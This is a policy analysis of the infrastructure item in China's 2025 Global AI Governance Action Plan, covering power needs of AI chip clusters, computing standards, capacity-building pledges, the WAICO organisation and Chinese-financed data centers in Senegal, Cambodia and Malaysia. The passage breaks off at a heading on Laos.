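# Digital infrastructure for the Global South in China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

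## What the 2025 plan says about infrastructure

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Plan) is a Chinese-led policy document on artificial intelligence (AI). The World AI Conference published it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Item 4 of its thirteen items, "Accelerating digital infrastructure construction", covers electricity, networks, computing facilities and data centers, and helping the Global South gain access to AI. "Global South" usually means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. China counts itself among them, which some dispute. Many of these countries have few of the facilities that AI services need. The main disagreement about item 4 is whether new facilities would give them their own capacity or create a new dependence on equipment suppliers.

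The World AI Conference is an annual trade fair and policy meeting that began in 2018. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) reports more than 800 exhibiting companies and 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions at the 2025 edition. Nine government ministries and agencies hosted the 2024 edition with the city of Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), and that year the organizers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the name. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang announced the Plan, a few days after the White House released its own AI action plan, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there.

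The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) calls on "all parties" to act. Item 1 lists these parties as governments, international organizations, companies, research institutions, social organizations and individual citizens. The Plan is not a treaty or a budget, has no signatories and creates no obligations.

The English translations also leave it unclear who is supposed to act. The official version of item 4 begins "We need to speed up", which sounds like a task for everyone. The newsletter Sinocism translated the same words as "We will speed up", which sounds like a Chinese promise. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, so both versions are translators' choices, and the English "will" is not enough to hold China to a pledge. A commentary in China Daily (2025) described the document as "jointly initiated by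 China and global partners" and its items as "13 concrete measures". The plan itself identifies no partners, and how concrete item 4 is depends on its clauses.

### The wording of item 4

Item 4 begins by listing clean power, next-generation networks, "intelligent computing power", data centers "and other infrastructure". Computing power is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialized chips. Chinese planners call computing power "intelligent" when it serves AI, to distinguish it from general-purpose computing and supercomputing. Data centers are the buildings that house, power and cool the machines. Engineers often describe an AI service as a stack of layers, with power at the bottom, then chips, data centers, cloud software, models and finally applications. Item 4 mostly covers the bottom layers, while items 3 and 5 cover applications and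 open-source software.

Item 4 of the 2025 plan uses the term "data centers". "Data infrastructure" comes from an earlier Chinese proposal at the United Nations, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), which mentions it alongside the fair use of global data. Some accounts of Chinese policy use the two terms interchangeably, but data infrastructure can mean databases, exchange platforms and rules for sharing, none of which requires a new data center.

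After the list comes a clause about improving the "layout" of "interoperable" AI and digital infrastructure. Layout means where facilities stand and how they fit together. Systems are interoperable when equipment from different makers or countries can exchange data and work jointly. The clause is carried over from Foreign Minister Wang's (2024) *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, which offered to work with developing countries on a "global layout of interoperable AI and digital infrastructure". The 2025 plan adds to that proposal the list of physical facilities and a "unified computing power standard system".

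According to the rest of the item, countries, "especially the Global South", should get support in developing AI technologies and services "in line with their national conditions", and help in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". On a generous reading, the phrase about national conditions protects a government's freedom to decide what it needs, which might be a crop-disease tool that runs over the mobile network rather than a large training facility. The phrase also means that the text sets no minimum for what a supplier must provide.

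Item 4 covers both developing and using AI, without ranking them. A hospital can use a model over the internet while the chips, software and engineers all stay abroad, but building or adapting a model requires access to compute and people who know how to work with it. The 2024 proposal was to help the Global South access AI and "keep up with the pace of AI advancements". The 2025 plan replaces the second aim with "utilizing" AI, which is more modest.

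### Power, networks, chips and buildings as a chain

The facilities in item 4 depend on one another. Chips can't run without steady electricity, and a data center with a poor network connection is of little use to anyone outside it. In a July 2025 report, the United Nations Secretary-General similarly grouped data storage, energy, computing power and stable connectivity as the baseline a country needs before it can experiment with AI.

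Lack of electricity often holds back digital infrastructure. Sub-Saharan Africa has 563 million people without electricity, 86 percent of the world total, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 7* (2026). New power stations do not always solve the problem. Chad opened a 50-megawatt (MW) solar plant, but the grid can take only 12 MW of its output because the country has just two substations and 467 kilometers of medium-voltage lines, Ecofin Agency reported.

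A cluster of 10,000 AI chips is a useful size for a rough estimate of power needs, because China's planners treat that number as a threshold. Their domestic computing plan, described below, includes clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips for training the largest models. Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, gives the power draw of two systems that a buyer might compare. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips and draws about 559 kilowatts (kW), including networking and storage, or 1.46 kW per chip. The GB200 NVL72, from the American company Nvidia, has 72 chips and draws 145 kW, or 2.01 kW per chip.

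Data centers also need power for cooling and other building loads. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by the power of the computing equipment. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average of 1.52, and 1.3 or lower at new large sites.

For comparison, Sierra Leone had 271 MW of installed generating capacity in 2025, according to its government's *National Energy Compact for the Republic of Sierra Leone*. The country is a low-income economy on the World Bank's list for fiscal 2026, which ASPNR's *World Bank Low-Income and Lower-Middle-Income Countries (FY2026)* reproduces.

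| 10,000 chips in | Computing equipment | Whole site at a PUE of 1.52 | Share of Sierra Leone's 271 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 systems | 14.6 MW | 22 MW | 8% |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems | 20.1 MW | 31 MW | 11% |

With a PUE of 1.3, the totals fall to 19 and 26 MW. The research group Epoch AI instead estimates a site's power by multiplying the rated power of the chips alone by 2.44. For 10,000 one-kilowatt chips, that gives 24 MW, so the totals are of the right order of magnitude.

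One building would therefore need roughly a tenth of the generating capacity of a country where 36 percent of people have electricity. Its share of actual output would be higher, because power stations rarely run at full capacity, while a busy cluster runs day and night. Clean power is more limited still, since solar, hydropower and biomass make up only 127 MW of the 271, and solar panels produce nothing after dark. The government plans to reach 1,120 MW by 2030, of which the Huawei cluster would take about 2 percent, but it also expects demand from large consumers such as mines to rise to 500 MW.

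The table makes the Huawei system look better than it is in one respect, because each Huawei chip does less work than an Nvidia chip. By Shilov's figures, Nvidia's system delivers 2.3 times as much computation per unit of power. A CloudMatrix installation would need about 70 MW, a quarter of Sierra Leone's capacity, to match 10,000 of the Nvidia chips. Where electricity is scarce, choosing a chip supplier therefore also means deciding how much of the grid's power to commit to computing.

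Few low-income countries have reason to begin with 10,000 chips. A single CloudMatrix system would draw about 0.85 MW with cooling, or 0.3 percent of Sierra Leone's capacity, and could run existing models for many public services. The most practical reading of "national conditions" is probably that the size of a facility has to suit the grid and what people will use it for.

### What a computing power standard does

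Item 4 refers to a "unified computing power standard system". China was already working on such a system at home. On 30 May 2025, two months before the conference, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a plan to connect public computing facilities across the country. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) compares using the planned network to plugging into an electrical grid.

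A wall socket works with any appliance because manufacturers and power companies have agreed on voltage, frequency, the shape of the plug and the unit on the meter. Compute is much less standardized. Each provider has its own interface, billing units and terms for describing its machines, and a program written for one maker's chips may need substantial rework before it runs on another's.

The ministry's plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection), addresses these obstacles one at a time. Every computing resource would get a code that records its owner, sector, location, type and specifications. Providers would use common interfaces and communication protocols. The plan also calls for shared rules for measuring, pricing and trading compute, and for software libraries that support chips of different designs. Once the system is finished, a university short of chips could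 search a national platform, find spare capacity in another province, send its job there through the same interface it uses at home and pay by a common measure. In *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity*, Liang and Cui (2025) single out this ability to move tasks between organizations, locations and chip designs.

China's deadlines are 2026 for a fairly complete set of standards, codes and rules, and 2028 for basic interconnection of public compute nationwide. The work is slow, even within one country and with one ministry in charge. *China Moves to Establish Comprehensive Computing Power Standards System*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports that in October 2025 the ministry asked for comments on a draft guideline under which China would write or revise more than 50 standards by 2027. SESEC's *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework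 Takes Shape with Draft Standards* reports that more than 60 experts and industry representatives met in Beijing in April 2026 over two further standards, on pooling AI compute and on connecting it to the network, and that both were still drafts. Item 4 mentions a worldwide standard in half a clause and sets no date for it.

A common standard could greatly benefit a developing country. A health ministry whose records and software run on one company's cloud cannot change supplier without high cost, a problem known as lock-in. Shared interfaces and portable software would lower that cost. The benefit depends on who writes the standard and whether rival suppliers adopt it. A standard that fits one country's equipment best would favor that country's firms, as critics argue. The domestic plan includes leading the world in interconnection technology through international standards and promoting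 a "Chinese solution" abroad, but item 8 of the 2025 Plan directs standards work to established international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. Item 4 does not specify whether its unified system would come from those bodies or grow out of the Chinese one.

### The companion items

Three other items add detail to item 4. Item 3, which is mainly about using AI in industry, farming, health care and other sectors, includes "the construction and sharing of intelligent infrastructure". Sharing matters to small economies because several neighbors could use one regional data center instead of each paying for its own and leaving it half empty. This would require good cables between them and laws that allow the data to cross borders.

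In Item 7, the Global AI Governance Action Plan proposes joint standards for energy and water efficiency (many data centers use water for cooling) and promotes low-power chips and efficient algorithms. The Sierra Leone example suggests that more efficient chips would save far more power than better cooling. Lowering the PUE from 1.52 to 1.3 through better cooling would save the Huawei cluster about 3 MW, while closing the efficiency gap between the two chip systems would save about 40 MW for the same amount of computation.

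Item 12 comes closest to specifying who should help. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to support developing countries by collaborating on AI infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories, running training programs and building datasets together. It also includes "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", where companies can find customers. The same sentence therefore covers both aid and export promotion, without specifying which projects would be gifts, loans or ordinary sales. China is presumably one of the leading countries, but the text does not list them, and "encourage" does not commit them to anything.

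### What is missing

Item 4 and its companions include no fund, loan terms or cost estimate. They also give no dates and no quantities, whether of megawatts, chips, data centers or countries served. No ministry or international body is assigned to carry out the item or report on it. The text uses both "Global South" and "developing countries" without defining either, so a government cannot tell whether it qualifies for help or where to apply. The text also does not specify who would own a data center after construction, who would run it, or whose law would govern the data inside.

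The plan lacks specifics partly because it is an appeal to all parties, and such an appeal cannot very well set other governments' budgets. But Chinese policy documents can be specific. The domestic computing plan has deadlines in 2026 and 2028, and even the 2024 proposal contained one countable promise, ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Sierra Leone's energy compact is an example of a working infrastructure plan. It divides an investment need of about 2.2 billion dollars between public and private sources, sets capacity targets for 2030, and lists tasks with the month in which each is due.

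Item 4 is a statement of priorities, and any facility has to come from a later program or contract that supplies the missing terms. Chinese government departments issued one such follow-up in July 2026, with computing power among its eight areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

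## Capacity building: from the 2024 plan to the pledges of 2026

Capacity building is help that leaves a country better able to develop, use and govern AI itself, through training, facilities, data or institutions. Since 2024 China has sponsored a series of documents on the subject, containing calls, offers and pledges, in increasing order of strength. A call is a request for everyone to act that commits no one in particular. An offer comes from a named party, usually in the phrase "China is ready to". A pledge adds a number and a date, so outsiders can later check whether China kept it. Item 4 of the 2025 Plan is a call, so a finance ministry cannot plan around it as it could around a pledge.

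### The UN resolution and the 2024 plan

The earliest of these documents is United Nations General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China proposed it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts 143 of the 193 member states as co-sponsors or supporters. In Yao's summary, the resolution emphasizes helping all countries, especially developing ones, to build AI capacity and gain a stronger voice in governance. Assembly resolutions of this sort are recommendations, so a government could co-sponsor the text without committing to pay for anything. Support was probably wide because governments can agree on the aim more easily than on who covers the cost.

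In September 2024 China followed with its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the 2024 Capacity-Building Plan). The first half of the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out five goals for everyone: infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, literacy and training, data, and safety. The second half lists ten Chinese actions, nine of which open with some version of "is ready to". In the other, the government "will hold" an unspecified number of short- and medium-term training programs. The only mention of money is a request that all parties "step up investments in AI capacity-building".

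Two of the ten actions concern infrastructure. China offers to work with other countries to "jointly develop AI infrastructure" in one and to improve data infrastructure in the other. The word "jointly" does not specify how the partners would share the cost.

Much of item 4 comes almost word for word from the first of the five goals, including the help with AI technologies and services and the aim that the Global South should "truly access" AI. The 2025 Plan added the list of facilities, the computing standard and the phrase "national conditions" to the infrastructure goal. The 2024 plan used a similar phrase, "based on local realities", for applications rather than infrastructure.

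The 2025 Plan no longer names China as the country offering help. The 2024 plan named China in its second half, though not in its infrastructure goal, and the 2025 Plan has no equivalent section. Item 12 keeps the offer to develop infrastructure and build joint laboratories, but as something that "leading countries in AI" should do. The 2025 Plan lists more facilities than the 2024 plan, but it is harder to identify who is offering to help build them. The change of format explains part of this, since a plan addressed to the whole world has less room for one country's promises.

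### Ten workshops

The 2024 plan made one pledge, to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. These were to follow a first workshop on AI capacity building that China had already held in 2024.

Public accounts of the result give few details. Four months after the deadline, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily published *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth* by Liu (2026), a researcher at Fudan. Liu reports "a series" of workshops where representatives of "multiple countries" discussed AI development, governance and applications. The article gives no total, list of countries or attendance figures, so it doesn't show whether China reached ten. Liu adds that China has expanded dedicated sessions for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries since the start of 2026, which suggests that the program continued past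 its deadline and became more regional.

Even a confirmed count of ten events would not measure skills. A week of talks could be useful for infrastructure if it taught officials to read a cloud contract or estimate how much power a data center needs. But running a data center takes electricians, network engineers and system administrators, who need months of practice on real equipment.

### The AI Plus initiative and Xi's pledges

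China's next proposal, the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, moved further from infrastructure. China put it forward in September 2025 at a meeting at UN headquarters in New York. "AI Plus" is the Chinese government's term for bringing AI into existing industries and services. According to Liu, the initiative has five areas: people's welfare, technology, industry, culture and the training of skilled workers. Infrastructure might fit under technology, but it is not a separate area. As Liu describes it, the initiative is a framework for others to join, closer to a call for participation than an offer of assistance.

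Liu's main example is a Chinese-Mozambican farming project in Gaza Province, Mozambique, which uses drones with China's BeiDou satellite navigation to map fields, plant rice and control pests on 5,333 hectares. Liu credits the drones with raising the rice yield from about 2.25 tonnes per hectare to more than 6. The article has no comparison with similar fields farmed without drones, so better seed, water or fertilizer may account for part of the gain. Still, a project like this can help farmers even if Mozambique has no data centers, which is the best argument for starting with applications in a country with a weak grid.

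President Xi Jinping made the most definite promises so far on 17 July 2026, at the opening of that year's World AI Conference. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he announced that within five years China would support developing countries by providing 5,000 "opportunities" in AI training and seminar programs, setting up AI application cooperation centers with six regional and political groupings, and enabling 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system.

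All three are pledges, since each has a quantity and a deadline in mid-2031. The 5,000 training places would average only about 38 for each of some 130 developing countries, or seven or eight a year. It is also unclear from the speech whether the places are for two-week seminars or longer courses, and training one engineer for a year may help a country more than dozens of short visits.

Two of the six partners for the centers are the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India and Central Asian states) and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The other four are regional bodies: ASEAN for Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, and CELAC for Latin America and the Caribbean. Some countries belong to more than one of the six, such as Egypt, which is in three, but the Pacific island states are not members of any.

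The centers are also the part of Xi's pledges most likely to include facilities. Yao reports that a China-SCO forum had already released a plan for one such center, covering digital infrastructure as well as industry and training. So at least one of the six was under way before the speech, and its remit is wider than the word "application" suggests. Xi did not mention equipment for any of them. He also did not say whether MAZU's forecasts would run on computers in the user's country or in China.

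### Affordable computing in the 2026 Cooperation Plan

On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning agency) and other departments released a separate document that returned to compute, the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development (the 2026 Cooperation Plan). Xinhua describes its eight actions as practical measures in response to UN appeals for cooperation on AI. The second action, on compute, is only a few lines long in the Chinese text that Beijing News published. It covers connecting computing facilities with one another, providing *puhui* computing services to developing countries, and jointly building infrastructure that runs on green energy.

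*Puhui* means roughly "benefiting everyone". Chinese officials use it for services that poorer customers can reach and afford, as in "inclusive finance". Xinhua's English summary uses "more inclusive". "Affordable" is also a fair translation, but the action includes no price, discount or subsidy that a customer could use to check whether a service is affordable.

Like those in item 4, the sentences in this action have no grammatical subject. The omission matters less here, because Chinese departments issued the document and almost certainly meant that China would provide the services. The action is therefore an offer, and it is more specific than the 2024 offer to develop infrastructure jointly. But it is not a pledge, because none of the eight actions includes a target, a sum of money or a deadline.

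Services and facilities would offer a country very different benefits and drawbacks. With a remote service, a university in Nairobi could run its computations at a data center in China and pay for the hours it used. This could begin quickly and would not draw on the local grid. But the supplier could raise prices or cut off access, and a hospital might not be allowed to send its records abroad. A jointly built data center in the country would bring equipment and some jobs, but would draw on the local grid. The text does not specify where the joint facilities would be built, so China could carry out the whole action without adding any computing capacity in a given developing country.

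Two other actions affect the choice. The data action includes cross-border "trusted data spaces", in which participants exchange data under agreed technical and legal controls. These would help with remote computing, which requires sending data to the machines. The open-source action includes support for countries that adapt open models to local needs. Adapting a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one, so a small facility with a few capable engineers could do useful work.

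Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", referring to WAICO, the organization Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The plan's timing and subjects fit that reading, but it does not name WAICO. It is also a Chinese government document, which WAICO's other members would have to accept as their own.

### WAICO

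In June 2026, the Chinese government held a press conference on speeding up preparations for WAICO (CGTN, 2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization based in the city, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

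The founding members include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, as listed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and by November the official figure was 38. Apart from China, most of the members named so far are more likely to seek help with compute than to finance it for others.

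According to Xinhua, WAICO has three priorities. The first is capacity building through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to match supply with demand, promote AI Plus projects suited to each country's conditions and encourage shared open-source work. The third is to support the UN's role and its development goals. Xinhua adds that members stay free to cooperate with outsiders, so joining should not prevent a government from buying American or European equipment.

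The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, six of which signed in July, gives a different list of functions. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open source. These are close to item 4's unified computing standard. WAICO could give developing countries a say in writing such a standard, depending on its voting rules and on whether manufacturers outside the membership adopted the result.

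Xinhua, the Foreign Ministry and RCC do not mention data centers, power supply, a budget or membership fees in their accounts of the agreement. Xinhua reports that the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, and describes the organization as a platform for exchange and cooperation. This makes it sound more like a forum than a development bank. WAICO could introduce a government that needs compute to a supplier, but the two would then have to agree on a contract and find the money.

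Xi told the conference on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being", but it was still being set up four months later. Signing the agreement usually signals an intention to join, and a state becomes bound when it ratifies or accepts it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to do so and would keep working to bring WAICO into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

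### Where the numbers are

Sorted by strength of statement, the Chinese documents form a fairly clear pattern.

| Document | Kind of statement | Compute and power | Numbers with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Capacity-Building Plan | Five goals for all; ten Chinese actions, mostly offers | Offer to develop AI infrastructure jointly | Ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 |
| 2025 Plan, item 4 | Call | Full list of facilities, plus a computing standard | None |
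| AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative (2025) | Closest to a call | Not one of the five areas | None in Liu's account |
| Xi's speech (2026) | Pledges | No pledge | 5,000 training places, centers with six groupings, weather warnings for 30 countries, all by mid-2031 |
| 2026 Cooperation Plan | Offer | Affordable services and green-powered facilities | None |

So far, every number with a deadline in the five documents is for training or applications, not chips, megawatts or data centers. There are only four such numbers, so one substantial computing pledge would break the pattern, and the six centers might still include equipment. Liu's article shows the same division, giving hectares and crop yields for work abroad but computing figures only for China, which had 306 green computing facilities and 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a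 thousand trillion calculations per second.

Part of the reason is that China can run a seminar by itself, at home and on its own budget, so it can promise a number in advance. A data center abroad needs a host government, a site, a grid connection, a buyer for its services and usually a loan, and any of them can fall through. The pattern also appears outside China. Under South Africa's 2025 presidency, the G20 group of large economies planned five AI innovation centers in Africa, which Yao also describes as supporting applications in farming, health care and education. The missing numbers do not prove that China will build little, because companies and banks can agree on projects that no action plan mentions.

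The firm promises cover the easier part of the task. Yao, who is sympathetic to Chinese policy, argues that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and short-term training, and should lead to local computing facilities and lasting skills. Xi's training places and weather system may well not meet that standard. The same report recommends that China provide "financial and technical support for AI infrastructure", including data centers in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, so this support was still being proposed a year after item 4.

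A checkable computing pledge could be small. By Liu's figure, one thousandth of China's capacity is 1,590 petaflops. Five or six of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, at about 300 petaflops each, would supply that much if both figures assume the same numerical precision. They would draw about 4.5 MW with cooling.

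## Belt and Road digital projects: who builds, pays and operates

China was financing cables and data centers abroad years before it published any AI plan. This work falls under the Belt and Road Initiative, the program China began in 2013 to finance and build infrastructure abroad. Its digital part, the Digital Silk Road, includes cables, mobile networks, data centers, cloud services and related agreements. Chinese ministries called for an "Information Silk Road" in 2015. In 2017, at the first Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, Xi spoke of a "digital silk road" and named AI among the fields for cooperation.

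The Digital Silk Road is a label with no budget or membership list of its own. Most activity under it uses four instruments: memoranda of understanding, which record what two sides intend to do but usually don't bind them; loans from Chinese state banks to governments; contracts under which companies such as Huawei build what the loans pay for; and investment by Chinese companies in facilities that they then run. Commentators often apply the label to company projects in which the Chinese government had no visible part.

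Item 4 does not mention the Belt and Road Initiative or the Digital Silk Road, although it covers much the same facilities. Other official texts connect AI with the Belt and Road. Xi launched China's 2023 AI governance initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, and the initiative's official web portal lists Xinhua's *China, Laos to jointly build AI innovation cooperation center* (2025) under "Projects". Radio Free Asia's *AI会成为中国的“一带一路2.0”吗？* (2026) discusses, without settling, whether AI will become "Belt and Road 2.0". These links are mostly political and don't show that a government can use item 4 to obtain a Belt and Road loan.

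### A state data center on a Chinese loan

In a loan-financed project, a ministry and a contractor usually first agree on a design and a price. The government then borrows from a Chinese state bank, most often the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), which offers concessional loans, on easier terms than the market's. The bank typically pays the contractor directly as the work advances. The contractor builds and equips the facility and hands it over ready to use, an arrangement called a turnkey project. A state agency then runs the facility, and the government repays the loan whether or not the facility attracts users.

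Senegal's national data center at Diamniadio, a new city near Dakar, followed this route. AidData, an American research lab that tracks Chinese development finance, records a concessional loan of 530 million yuan (about $83 million at the time) that China Eximbank and the government signed on 24 November 2015. The loan financed the third phase of an e-government program, which consisted of 2,565 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, a data center and links to 300 administrative buildings. Its terms are unknown, so outsiders can't calculate what Senegal owes each year. Huawei had carried out the two earlier phases for a total of $100 million. According to Georgetown University research, China Eximbank loans financed almost all of Huawei's government contracts in Senegal.

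Published costs for the center differ widely. The Southern African Times' *Senegal to move all government data to Huawei-run Data Centre* (2021) gives 46 billion CFA francs, or 70 million euros. South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* gives $150 million from China Eximbank. The larger figure may be the size of a whole loan rather than the cost of the building. Another AidData record lists a China Eximbank loan of 1.05 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, for a Diamniadio data center and other digital infrastructure. It is unclear whether the two loans paid for separate buildings or parts of one center.

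At the launch in June 2021, President Macky Sall ordered the government to move all state data and platforms into the data center, including data then held abroad. Huawei supplied equipment and technical support, but Developing Telecoms named Senegal's State Informatics Agency as the center's manager and reported 500 square meters of hosting space. The order came about six months before the first phase was due to open, so it shows only what the government intended. It is unclear how much state data the center holds today. The center was meant to host government records and systems, which takes far less power than training AI models and requires few specialized chips.

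Lenders other than Chinese banks also finance such projects. Mauritania, Senegal's northern neighbor, opened a national data center in May 2025 with a 15-million-euro loan from the European Investment Bank, according to *Construction of a Datacenter in Nouakchott, Mauritania* (2025), a notice from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The expected benefit in the notice is stronger "digital sovereignty", which Sall also promised in Senegal.

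### Commercial cloud investment

In a commercial investment, a cloud company looks for a market with enough paying customers. It builds a data center there or rents space in someone else's, installs its own servers, and sells storage, computing and AI services by the hour or by the task. A cloud region is a group of such sites serving one area. The host government grants permits, arranges grid access and sets the data rules. The government takes on no debt and loses nothing if the venture fails, but it has no claim on the servers if the company leaves.

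Chinese cloud companies are expanding quickly abroad. Ma (2026), in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*, reports that Alibaba Cloud will open its first regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within a year and expand in Malaysia, Germany, France and the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba aims to have more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide by 2032. Tencent Cloud is investing over $150 million in its first Middle East region, in Saudi Arabia, according to Yao. BytePlus, the business cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, will enter Saudi Arabia using existing data centers owned by the Saudi telecom operator Mobily.

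None of the seven countries in Alibaba's announcement is on the World Bank's list of low- and lower-middle-income countries for fiscal 2026, and five are high-income economies. Alibaba also has older cloud regions in Indonesia and the Philippines, so its network is not limited to rich countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) points to Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa and Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centers across Africa. South Africa is one of the continent's richer countries. Africa as a whole has less than 1 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to an industry survey in Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026).

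The business model explains this pattern. Investors who recover their costs from customers need many customers and reliable power, and the countries that item 4 most concerns are short of both. Companies in those countries can still rent computing from a cloud region in Dubai or Johannesburg.

### Cambodia's sovereign cloud

Cambodia combines the two routes. The Phnom Penh company ByteDC Solutions opened its data center on 11 May 2023. Data Center Dynamics reports up to 3 MW of power for computing equipment and a target power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.8 or below, somewhat worse than the industry average. ByteDC later signed a memorandum with Huawei, and in 2025 it launched ByteDC Cloud, which runs on Huawei Cloud Stack, Huawei's software for operating a cloud inside a customer's own data center.

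*ByteDC Launches First High-Performance Sovereign Cloud in Cambodia*, a sponsored article from B2B Cambodia, presents the service as a "sovereign cloud" for ministries, regulators, banks and companies. Such a cloud keeps computing inside a country and under its law, though it often runs on a foreign supplier's technology. As advertising, the article is better evidence of whom ByteDC hopes to serve than of who has signed up.

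The building also has limited capacity for AI computing. Cambodia Investment Review says it can hold up to 1,000 server racks. If all of them were in use, 3 MW would provide 3 kW per rack, which suits ordinary business servers. Five of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 AI systems would use nearly all of the building's power. ByteDC could install a few AI servers and run existing models for Cambodian offices, but it could not train a large model there.

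Each arrangement leaves ownership and debt with different parties. The table gives the usual position, which a particular contract can change.

| | State center on a loan (Senegal) | Chinese cloud region (Alibaba, Tencent) | Local operator with Chinese software (Cambodia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The state | The cloud company or a local landlord | The local operator |
| Equipment | The state, with supplier support | The cloud company | The local operator, with software under license |
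| Data | State bodies, on machines that a state agency runs | Customers, on the cloud company's machines | Customers, on the local operator's machines |
| Debt | The government owes the Chinese bank | Any debt is the company's | Any debt is the operator's |

Cambodia's arrangement would appeal to a government that wants control of the machines without public debt. It depends on a local company having enough capital and on Huawei continuing to update the software.

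### Malaysia's Huawei chips

On 19 May 2025 a group of companies led by the Malaysian firm Skyvast launched an AI facility in Kuala Lumpur. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* describes a plan to deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips by 2026 and run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on them. At the launch, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching presented the project as a national achievement. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project* reports that, by Teo's account, the system in place that day ran on only eight of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

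The official position changed within two days. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited the speech as a reason to loosen American limits on chip sales to other countries. Teo's office then retracted the remarks about Huawei without explanation, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. On 21 May the trade ministry, MITI, denied any official role. MITI's *AI-powered government infrastructure must go through appropriate due diligence* (2025) adds that Malaysia would comply with "all applicable export control laws".

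The reference to export controls was probably deliberate. Malay Mail (2025) connects the episode with guidance that the US Commerce Department had just issued. The guidance warned companies that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Chinese AI chips therefore carry a legal risk for buyers that Chinese cables and solar panels do not.

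In July 2026 Yao nonetheless called Malaysia the first country in Southeast Asia with a sovereign "full-stack AI ecosystem", and said Skyvast was operating infrastructure on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's models. Yao repeated the claim from the launch without mentioning the retraction or the ministry's denial. Skyvast may well be running Chinese chips, which it could have bought through an intermediary, but Yao doesn't say how many. The 3,000 chips are still only planned, and the project is private.

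### Laos: an agreement, a study and a prototype

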